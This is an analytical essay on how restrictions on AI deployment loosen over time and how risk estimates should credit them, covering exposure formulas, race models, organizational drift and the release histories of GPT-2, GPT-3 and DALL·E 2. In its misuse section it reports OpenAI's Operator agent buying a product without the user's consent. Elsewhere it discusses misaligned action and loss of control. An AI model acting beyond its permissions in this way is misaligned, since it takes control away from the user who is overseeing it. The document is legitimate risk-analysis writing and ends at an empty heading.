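# How restrictions on AI deployment loosen over time, and how risk models should credit them

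## Deployment restrictions and the exposure term in a risk estimate

Developers of large AI models often limit a new model when they release it. They may admit only selected customers, cap the number of requests, block the model's internet access, or withhold its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. A deployment restriction is any such limit, set by the developer or a government, on who may use a model, how much, for what, or with which tools. Developers intend many of these limits to be temporary. In a staged release, they widen access in steps and study the effects of each step before taking the next. The usual end point is general release, when any paying or registered user in a supported country can use the model without individual approval.

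Restrictions affect a risk estimate because harm depends on both how dangerous each use of a model is and how much the model is used. A restriction's credit is the fraction by which analysts lower the estimate because the restriction is in force. If the restriction later lapses, meaning that it stops having an effect for any reason, and use has grown in the meantime, the estimate will have been too low, possibly by a factor of ten or more. The credit also depends on the kind of harm. In misuse, a person asks for harmful help and the model gives it. A misaligned action is one that the model takes against the intentions of its developer and its user. Developers adopted most restrictions with misuse in mind, and a restriction's credit against misuse does not automatically apply to misaligned action.

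### What a restriction limits

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists tools a developer can use to restrict a model after release, most of which are also available at launch. The developer can limit access by blocking particular users or admitting only those on a list. It can limit the amount of use by capping the number of prompts per hour, calls to outside programs, end users, or applications that customers build. It can also narrow what the model does by shortening its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), filtering its output, preventing it from browsing the web, or restricting it to answering questions rather than carrying out tasks.

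Fine-tuning needs separate treatment. A customer who fine-tunes a model trains it further on data the customer chooses, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that this can raise the model's abilities in a particular field to a dangerous level. Fine-tuning also weakens the developer's safety tests as evidence, because the developer ran them before the customer changed the model.

Developers can also restrict access to a model's weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged release methods in six levels, from fully closed through staged, hosted and cloud-based access to downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) separates models that anyone may download from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the training data and source code. Solaiman adds that a developer can require approval even for downloads. For a risk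 estimate, the important distinction is between hosted access and download. While the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can use what the governance researcher Shevlane called structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Once outsiders hold the weights, they can remove the filters and ignore the caps. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" on open models, so nearly every other restriction depends on keeping the weights from outsiders.

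Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, who studied how people might lose control of AI systems, provide the most useful vocabulary for describing limits on what a model can do. They divide the outside conditions of a model's behaviour into deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the use case and the environment. A model that transliterates old documents in a military archive and a model that helps to select targets are both used by the military, but a malfunction has very different consequences in the two places. An affordance is a resource or channel through which the model can act. For example, a model can use its skill at corresponding with people by email only if it has access to the infrastructure for sending and receiving it. A permission is an authorization to act through an affordance without asking a person first. In their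 social-media example, a model can reach a site and read the posts on it but has no authorization to publish. Conversely, a model with permission to post cannot use that permission if it cannot reach the site.

Stix and colleagues recommend granting a model only the affordances and permissions that its task requires. One advantage is that this does not depend on agreement about which capabilities are dangerous and at what level, and they find no such agreement. They concede that each limit also makes the model less useful, and they expect economic and strategic incentives to push toward broader grants.

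### The basic model

Exposure is the amount of use in which a misaligned action could do the harm in question. Reliability engineering has long used this idea. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary* defines exposure time as the time during which the events of interest can occur, with units such as reactor-critical-years and system-operating-hours. For an AI model, the unit might be a session or an agent-hour, where an agent is a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Which use counts depends on the risk pathway, the specified sequence of events by which the model could cause serious harm. If the pathway requires the model to act over the internet, sessions without internet access do not count, just as a reactor accumulates no critical-years while it is shut down.

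Let E(t) be the exposure per unit of time at time t, for instance sessions per day, and let p(t) be the per-use rate, the probability that one unit of exposure produces the harmful action. E(t) is the exposure term. The expected number of harmful events over a period T is then

N = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) E(t) dt

and, if events are independent once p and E are given, the probability of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−N).

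The second formula follows from considering sessions one by one. If session i has probability pᵢ of going wrong, the chance that none does is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls one minus this product the aggregate risk. When every pᵢ is tiny, the product is very close to e raised to minus the sum of the pᵢ, and over a long period that sum becomes the integral.

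Suppose that the per-use rate is one in a billion sessions and that customers would run 100 million sessions a year without any restriction. Over a year, N is 0.1 and P is 9.5%. (NASA's *Risk Failure Probability and Failure Rate* uses the same arithmetic for a flood with a mean interval of 100 years, which has a 9.5% chance of striking at least once in ten years.) If a restriction cuts exposure by 90%, to 10 million sessions, and stays in force all year, N falls to 0.01 and P to about 1.0%. The credit for the restriction is therefore 90% on the expected number of events and nearly 90% on the probability.

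The two credits differ when the risk is high. With a per-use rate of one in ten million, the same restriction lowers N from 10 to 1 but P only from almost 100% to 63%. Analysts can get P wrong in such cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The paper correctly states that this makes one harmful output a day on average, but its footnote also gives the probability of at least one as 1, when it is again 63%.

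Analysts also have to decide where in the formula a restriction belongs. Removing an affordance takes sessions out of E for any pathway that needs that affordance. Requiring a person to approve each purchase leaves those sessions in E and lowers p. Either treatment is defensible, as long as the same restriction isn't counted in both E and p.

Cutting sessions by 90% cuts expected events by 90% only if the sessions removed are as dangerous on average as the ones that remain. There is reason to doubt this, because Jones and colleagues found that risk is often concentrated in the few queries most likely to set off the behaviour. Suppose the customers who keep access run long agent tasks with broad permissions, and their per-use rate of events is five times everyone else's. Cutting sessions by 90% then cuts expected events by only 64%.

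The independence condition matters more. Nobody knows p, and all copies of a model share the same weights, so a harmful disposition in one copy is likely to be present in all of them. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the model has a per-use rate of one in a million, and that otherwise the rate is zero. The average is one in a billion, as before. If the model has the nonzero rate, N is 100 without the restriction and 10 with it, and at least one event is practically certain in both cases. The restriction therefore reduces the expected number of events by 90% but leaves the probability of at least one at 0.1%. If the model does have the nonzero rate, the restriction also delays the first event from about four days to about five weeks on average. This delay has little value unless the developer would notice a warning sign and act on it within those weeks.

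Both p and E can also change over time. A new model version, a customer's fine-tuning or a wider set of permissions can raise p while E grows with sales. For this reason, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) write of a "time-varying failure surface" in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They also warn that a safety assessment can collapse when an assumption about a mitigation fails. In the worked case, the assumption was that the restriction would stay in force all year. If its end date is uncertain, the calculation has to average over the possible dates.

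### Why protection against misuse may not reduce misalignment exposure

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that detects and blocks requests or answers in a dangerous subject area, such as biological weapons. It helps against misuse because the dangerous content appears in the request or the answer. But it does little against misaligned action, because the sessions in which a misaligned agent could do damage are mostly ordinary ones, such as a request for a code change, an inbox summary or a cheaper flight. Stix and colleagues cite a case in which a user told Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through a web browser, to find the cheapest option for a product. Operator bought one without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before purchases. The harm was trivial, and they class the case as a deviation, well short of loss of control, but neither the request nor the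 answer contained anything a weapons classifier would detect.

A cap on the number of customers reduces both the number of would-be misusers and the number of ordinary agent sessions, so a risk estimate should give it some credit for each. Other restrictions fall between this case and restrictions that reduce only one of the two.

| Restriction | Effect on misuse | Effect on exposure to misaligned action |
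|---|---|---|
| Safeguard classifier for weapons topics | Blocks many of the requests that matter | Almost none |
| Ban on known bad actors | Large for those actors | Almost none, since few sessions disappear |
| Cap on customers | Fewer possible misusers | Roughly proportional to the sessions it removes |
| Cap on prompts per hour | Slows each misuser | Largest for long agent runs |
| No internet access or code execution | Small where the answer itself is the danger | Removes every pathway that needs the tool |
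| Weights withheld | Keeps filters and bans in force | No cut by itself, but keeps caps and tool limits in force |

Even a strict cap on customers does not limit use by the developer's own staff. Employees may run agents on a new model inside the company's systems before any customer does, and these sessions matter most for some risk pathways.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on which safeguards it will apply at which level of capability, covers safeguards against malicious users and safeguards against a misaligned model in separate sections of an appendix. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the standard for each is to "sufficiently" minimize the risk, which leaves open how much reduction in exposure would be enough.

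### Four ways a restriction ends

A developer may lift a restriction because evidence shows that the danger is smaller than it feared, or that another safeguard now covers it. It may also lift the restriction under pressure from customers, investors or competitors. Users or outsiders may get around it, or the weights may leak. Or the restriction may formally remain in place while nobody enforces it. All four are lapses, and each raises E. "Erosion" refers only to lapses in which protection shrinks while the danger stays the same.

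Lifting a restriction on the basis of evidence is therefore how staged release is meant to work, not a form of erosion. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of deployers because a gradual release gives the developer time to find problems while the damage is still limited. When a restriction is lifted this way, E in the formula goes up, but the analyst has grounds for a lower p.

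However, a clean record under a cap is often not strong enough evidence for the new scale. If 10 million sessions pass without a harmful event, the usual 95% upper bound on the per-use rate is about three in ten million. At that rate, 100 million sessions a year would produce 30 events. Jones and colleagues partly address this by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour and extrapolating from the highest probabilities. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method relies on later queries being of the same kind as the test queries, and lifting a restriction tends to bring in new users with new tasks.

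Lifting a restriction under pressure is erosion, because E rises even though nobody has learned anything about p. It is also hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models on which many customers have built products.

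Circumvention may be sudden or slow. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. An analyst would model that breach as a single jump in the exposure term E. Password sharing among people who know an approved user is gradual, so "erosion" fits, although Solaiman maintains that gating is still a real barrier.

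An unenforced restriction may never have protected anyone. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a ban on high-stakes applications requires the developer to check who its customers are. If the developer checked at launch and later stopped, the ban's protection eroded, but if it never checked, the ban deserved no credit from the start.

Real decisions can mix these causes. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical company that raises its model's limit on prompts per hour after a long period of safe use and requests from users. Agents built on the model, which previously had to stop a few minutes into each hour, become practical. Adoption surges, and people use the agents for a destabilization campaign against a small country. The company restores the limit for all but a few safety-critical customers, then lifts it again some months later, after identifying the culprits and putting new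 tracking in place. The second loosening rests on evidence and a replacement safeguard. The first had less support than it appeared to, because the safe record came from agents that could run for only a few minutes at a time, and the company could have learned little from it about agents that run all day.

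## Theories of why restrictions weaken under competition

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer loosened a restriction because of evidence or pressure, since the developer announces the same new terms either way. In the benign case, the developer has relevant test results or operating experience before it acts, loosens the restriction no further than they support, and would have done the same without competitors. Four theories explain why developers might loosen restrictions without new evidence.

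### Races between developers

In the best-known race model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

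Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the added risk costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

s = µ/(en),

and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is larger than en, cutting corners gains too little and every team chooses full safety.

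With two firms, µ = 1 and e = 1, each firm chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would prefer an agreement on full safety, which would give each an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.25 in the race. But either firm could gain by breaking the agreement. If its rival stays at full safety, a firm does best by cutting its own safety level to about 0.82. This raises its chance of winning to two in three and its expected payoff to 0.54, while its rival's expected payoff falls to 0.33.

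The result is sensitive to the inputs. The probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80% with five firms instead of two, and to 67% with two firms that know each other's capabilities. If e is 0.5, two firms choose full safety and the danger disappears. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives reasons why e might be low for companies: being first may not be worth much, or a disaster may damage the wider economy they all depend on.

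Armstrong and colleagues model a single choice, whereas a deployment restriction erodes over time. They suggest that teams could reach the equilibrium through a series of small cuts, each made in response to other teams' cuts, which they call a ratchet. This is the part of their argument closest to erosion, but their formulas leave out how long each step takes.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes companies that may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and that may all want less risk than they are taking. But a company may lose its lead if it alone bears the expense of testing and delay. The paper calls this a collective action problem and lists five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company whose caution others do not match, small gains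 from exploiting others' caution, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

A more recent model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), separates two motives for speed. In the model, each lab wants the commercial prize and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, a danger Gan interprets as misalignment. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. Removing the contest for the prize closes most of the gap in catastrophe risk between these two cases. But Gan set the strength of that contest to make racing labs spend half their computing power on research, so the result is not evidence that real competition is this strong.

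In Gan's model, labs also gain nothing from serving customers. Serving them uses chips that research also needs, so a lab in such a race might keep a cap on customers and run its newest model mostly in-house. Race pressure would then raise internal exposure while the public restriction stayed in place. The theory predicts that a cap on customers will lapse only if it also assumes that wider access brings revenue or market position the developer cannot get otherwise.

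*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is rational and rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing raises the racer's own risks, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which racing can continue indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. If the model is right, companies' beliefs about the danger matter as much as how hard they compete.

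### Why competition need not reduce safety

In the summary of her talk *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, Askell asks why companies in most industries compete without a collapse in safety. The usual explanation in law and economics is that customers avoid products they know to be unsafe or pay less for them, unsafe releases damage a company's reputation, and courts and regulators make companies pay for harm. Moving second can also be an advantage. Askell and colleagues note that a late entrant can build on the leader's research and faces less uncertainty about regulation.

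These incentives discourage some misaligned actions more than others. A customer whose agent buys the wrong product will notice and may leave, which gives the developer a commercial reason to keep an approval step. But customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, and some harms fall on people who never bought it. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Rare misaligned actions that mainly harm outsiders involve both problems, so market incentives do least to prevent them.

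There is some evidence that developers add safeguards while competing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This counts against the simplest theory, that competition only weakens restrictions. However, the companies still released the models, and such safeguards probably reduced sales far less than a cap on customers would have.

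Competition has also made some products less safe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites Ford, which planned to design and build a new car in only 25 months as imports took market share, and Boeing, which hurried to match Airbus with a more fuel-efficient aircraft. These cases are well known because they ended in disaster, so they are evidence that competition can reduce safety, but not of how often it does.

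Coordination could remove the competitive pressure, but it is unclear how much one company can achieve alone. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which adding firms makes the race faster and less safe. In that model, if one firm credibly commits to moving cautiously, its rivals also slow down. In Gan's calibration, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs.

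If a developer loosened a restriction because of competition, the change should come soon after a rival's release or a loss of customers, and similar restrictions should last longer where the developer has a secure lead. The change should instead follow a safety finding, regardless of what rivals are doing, if the developer made it because new evidence showed less risk. This test is imperfect because a rival's release can also provide evidence about safety. If a comparable model has run for months without the feared harm, a lower estimate of harm per use may be justified. Loosening within days of the rival's release, before its model had much of a track record, would be better evidence of a race.

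### An experiment with a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Their game builds on an earlier family of models, including the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which unsafe developers move faster, avoid the cost of precautions and bear the resulting risk themselves.

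The main analysis covers 338 of the 471 people recruited online. Each participant played a company competing with one anonymous opponent. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

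The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings from the game. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round game, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each with the 10% maximum, 27 with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum. Yet participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time with the 10% maximum, 55.8% with the 60% maximum and 56.4% with the 90% maximum.

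Neither of the preregistered hypotheses was supported. Participants did not behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after the results had departed from their original model.

The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the full regressions, a player in an average race position who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the analysis planned in advance, this effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

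The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the effect of race position was barely significant in one full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated relationship was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

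Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the race was short and stylised, that the risk fell only on the player who took it, and that their regressions do not establish causes. More importantly for the theory, they also note that every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition adds. It gives modest support to the idea that people match a rival's risky choice. It provides no evidence about the benign reading, since a choice of Unsafe never depended on new evidence that the technology was safe.

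Models and experiments of this kind can show the direction of an effect but not its rate. A round of the game does not correspond to any number of months, and Gan took the 18-month racing period from someone else's scenario. An analyst therefore cannot turn the 64% share of Unsafe choices into a lapse rate, the probability per unit of time that a restriction still in force lapses. Expert surveys don't provide a lapse rate either. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6% over five years. With practical mitigations in place, the panel's estimate was no higher than 10%. Both figures are estimates of the chance of harm rather than of how long any restriction will last.

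### Promises that become costly to keep

A developer may also have reason to break its own promise even if no rival cuts corners. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, known as time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain. Its best policy is to announce that it will not pay for flood protection. But once people have built houses there, protecting them becomes the better choice. People who foresee this will build despite the announcement.

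A developer might promise to cap access to a new model until outside researchers have finished a safety study. The promise is worth 10 units to the developer at launch, because regulators hold back and cautious customers sign contracts. Keeping the cap will later cost 6 units in lost sales, so the promise is worth making. A year later, the developer already has the 10 units and can save 6 by breaking the promise. It will break it unless the penalty in lost trust, lawsuits or fines is larger than that. If a competitor's product raises the cost of the cap to 9 units, a penalty of 7, which would have been enough to deter the developer before, no longer is.

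The argument assumes that the developer benefits from the promise before it bears the full burden of keeping it, and that nothing binds it later. Reputation weakens the second assumption. If a company expects to make many promises, breaking one reduces the value of the others, although this deters it less when the product at stake could decide its future. Contracts and law can bind it more firmly. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, credibility is valuable because rivals slow down only if they believe the commitment. Once they have slowed down, however, the company that made the commitment may be tempted to speed up.

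A promise may also include a condition for ending it. For example, a developer may say from the start that it will keep a cap only until a competitor releases a comparable model. Lifting the cap at that point is consistent with the promise, but it is not evidence of safety. A risk estimate should treat the competitor's release as a known way for the restriction to lapse.

An analyst can distinguish time inconsistency from the benign reading by comparing the conditions the developer set when it adopted the restriction with its reasons for lifting it. If the developer said it would lift the restriction once the model passed a particular test, and the model has passed, the benign reading is plausible. If the developer rewrites or drops that condition after the restriction has become more burdensome, with no new safety result, time inconsistency is the better explanation. Safety frameworks allow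 this comparison if their earlier versions remain available.

### Drift inside an organization

The theories so far assume that somebody decides to loosen a restriction. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how protection can weaken without such a decision. He pictured everyday work as moving within a space that has three boundaries, beyond which the organization loses too much money, staff have more work than they can accept, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push away from the financial boundary, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary, which is harder to see than a budget or a full working day.

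Layers of protection can hide this movement. If several safeguards stand between an error and an accident, weakening one usually has no visible effect, and the people responsible for it may not know that others have weakened theirs. Rasmussen argued that major accidents, including the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, followed a gradual movement of this kind under cost pressure.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people came to accept such changes in the years before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' rubber seals that the design did not allow for. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, and engineers and managers reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that most of the people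 involved were following their organization's procedures as they understood them.

The shuttle program's 24 safe flights before *Challenger* was lost were weak evidence of safety. At the usual 95% confidence level, 24 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. A clean record of agent sessions is even weaker evidence if staff have been checking the sessions less and less closely.

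Suppose an agent must get a person's approval before it changes a company's software. At first the reviewer reads every change. As the agent improves and the number of requests grows, the reviewer skims them, then approves them in batches. In practice the agent can now make changes without careful review, although nobody decided to allow that. The written rule still requires approval, so a risk estimate based on it would still give the restriction full credit.

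Tight budgets, tight schedules and fatigue are enough to cause drift even without a commercial rival, as the shuttle program shows, although competition can worsen all three. Drift is not inevitable, and Rasmussen thought that organizations could resist it by making the safety boundary visible to the people doing the work. Some shortcuts are sensible, because experience can show that a check never catches anything.

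Drift differs from learning in how the change comes about. An organization that has learned a check is unnecessary can point to a review of the evidence and a revised rule. With drift, the rule stays the same, but there are shorter reviews, fewer refusals or more exceptions in the logs. Staff who have drifted also respond to an anomaly by widening their definition of normal, whereas staff following the evidence would investigate it and tighten the restriction if necessary.

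### The argument that access will keep widening

Stix and colleagues argue that the incentives to give AI systems broader affordances and permissions also apply across society as a whole. They expect that as AI capabilities improve, organizations will use AI where it is now too complex or costly to deploy, including in defense and government. Eventually, they argue, society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has, or can get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not entirely remove the danger.

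They go on to argue that society is then very likely to face a loss of control at some point, describing every deployment as "a roll of the dice" unless the probability of a trigger is zero. This step is weaker than the first. Repeated risk makes an event nearly certain only if the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of the event over a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance never exceeds about 2%. Stix and colleagues accept that safeguards could in theory hold off the harm indefinitely, though they expect this to be difficult, and they do not estimate the probabilities.

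The first step affects a risk estimate more directly, because wider affordances raise exposure. It also shifts attention from the developer to its customers, who often decide what an agent may do in their own systems. Customers have reasons for caution as well as speed. A bank that gives an agent too much access may suffer the losses itself, and Bengio and colleagues note that malfunctions can reduce trust and slow adoption. Like other market incentives, this incentive for caution works best for harms that the customer would notice and pay for.

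Both incentives and evidence would lead average permissions to grow, so the order of change would be more informative about which is responsible. If evidence is responsible, organizations should widen permissions first for tasks where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, extend them to other tasks only after a good record on similar work, and withdraw them after serious incidents. If incentives are responsible, permissions should widen fastest where the savings or strategic gains are largest, including where there is little record to rely on, and stay wide after incidents.

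## Release histories from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Between 2019 and 2023, developers announced most changes in access to their best-known models and usually gave a reason, so outsiders can check whether new evidence came before or after a restriction loosened. Most of these models could only produce text or images, and their developers restricted them because of misuse or a shortage of computing capacity. In one case, Microsoft limited Bing Chat because of the model's own behaviour.

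### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues text a user supplies, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives misuse as the reason, with examples such as misleading news articles, impersonation and phishing. At first OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

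In November OpenAI said that it had kept to its original staged release plan even though others had released larger models since August. That is nearly right, but OpenAI only introduced staged release in a May update. Its February announcement gave no schedule and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. In that discussion, in August, OpenAI said that it expected to release the full model "in a few months" unless its research partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It released the full model about eleven weeks later, without dropping a condition, and had set no earlier timetable to shorten.

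Withholding the model also gave less protection as time passed. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. By November it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

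Other findings gave reasons for more caution. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector of machine-written text would have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too little to rely on alone. However, OpenAI had never made a working detector a condition of release.

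Commercial pressure was weak because OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time; Business Insider describes the service it launched in 2020 as its first commercial product. The dispute about OpenAI's motive was over its decision to withhold the model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reports that many academic researchers saw no reason for withholding it except publicity, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes the same split in opinion. Whatever the motive, the end of the restriction looks much more like a completed staged release than like erosion.

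### GPT-3 and the review of applications

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 on its own servers. Customers' software sent requests to the model and received answers through an application programming interface (API). The API opened as a private beta on 11 June 2020, and developers had to ask for access. OpenAI (2020) explained that it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology, but could adjust access to a hosted model if harmful uses appeared. It also said that selling access would help pay for its research, and that it meant to broaden access over time.

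OpenAI also restricted what customers built. According to answers it updated in September 2020, every application needed its approval before going live. Reviewers asked how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the customer would deal with misuse. OpenAI listed features that made an application safer, including human review of outputs, limits on input and output length, and active monitoring. OpenAI wrote these rules against misuse, but they would also constrain a misaligned model, because they discourage customers from leaving it to work unsupervised on open-ended tasks. GPT-3 was too weak an agent for this to matter much, but for a more capable model, such a review would deserve some credit for reducing the risk of misaligned action.

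OpenAI removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021, after 525 days. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress with safeguards, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. It kept its review of applications and published a list of prohibited content on the same day. The list banned adult material, for example, because OpenAI's system could not reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable uses. Looking back on the API's first two years, OpenAI found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI introduced the safeguards before it widened access, and it kept an important check, so the order of events fits the benign reading.

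The end of the application review is harder to classify. OpenAI announced it on 1 March 2023, the day it launched the ChatGPT and Whisper APIs (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs*, 2023). OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributes the change to better automated monitoring. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson also cited reviewers' approval of "the overwhelming majority of apps". The article points out that automation would let OpenAI approve more apps while it was under growing pressure to make a profit.

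A high approval rate is weak evidence that a review is unnecessary. It may mean that almost no customer wanted to build anything dangerous, but it may also mean that customers who expected a refusal never applied, or changed their designs first. In those cases the review was deterring dangerous applications, and removing it would bring them back.

Monitoring after launch can work as well as approval beforehand. Suppose that a dangerous application would otherwise run for a year. A review that stops half of such applications receives a credit of 50%. Monitoring that finds all of them after an average of 30 days receives 92%, and monitoring that finds half of them equally quickly receives 46%. These figures assume that monitoring can detect the danger when it appears. OpenAI said that it would look for problematic applications in customers' traffic, which suits spam or harassment. This search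 could miss a misaligned action inside an ordinary application, whereas under the old review OpenAI would at least have asked whether a person was checking the output.

### DALL·E 2

OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in spring 2022, then admitted about 1,000 people a week. On 20 July it began to invite a million people from the waitlist. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) explains that, to prevent deceptive images, the service rejected requests for the likeness of a public figure and uploads that contained realistic faces.

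On 19 September 2022, OpenAI told DALL-E 2 users by email that they could now upload and edit images of faces, and said that a better safety system had made this possible. The ban on imitating public figures stayed. OpenAI removed the waitlist on 28 September, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) confirms the date. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI credits the change to lessons from real use, which had led to stronger filters and new ways to detect misuse.

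Competition may also explain the timing. Stability AI had published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August, so people who wanted a capable image generator no longer had to wait for OpenAI. That put commercial pressure on OpenAI and reduced the protection its waitlist provided. Better filters and a new rival arrived within the same few months, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which of them led OpenAI to end the waitlist.

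When the waitlist ended, OpenAI counted more than 1.5 million users and two million images a day. On 3 November, 36 days later, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than three million users and four million images a day. Removing the waitlist may not have caused all of this growth, since use had already been rising during the beta. But an estimate of November's exposure based on September's would have been too low by a factor of two.

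### GPT-4 and limits on capacity

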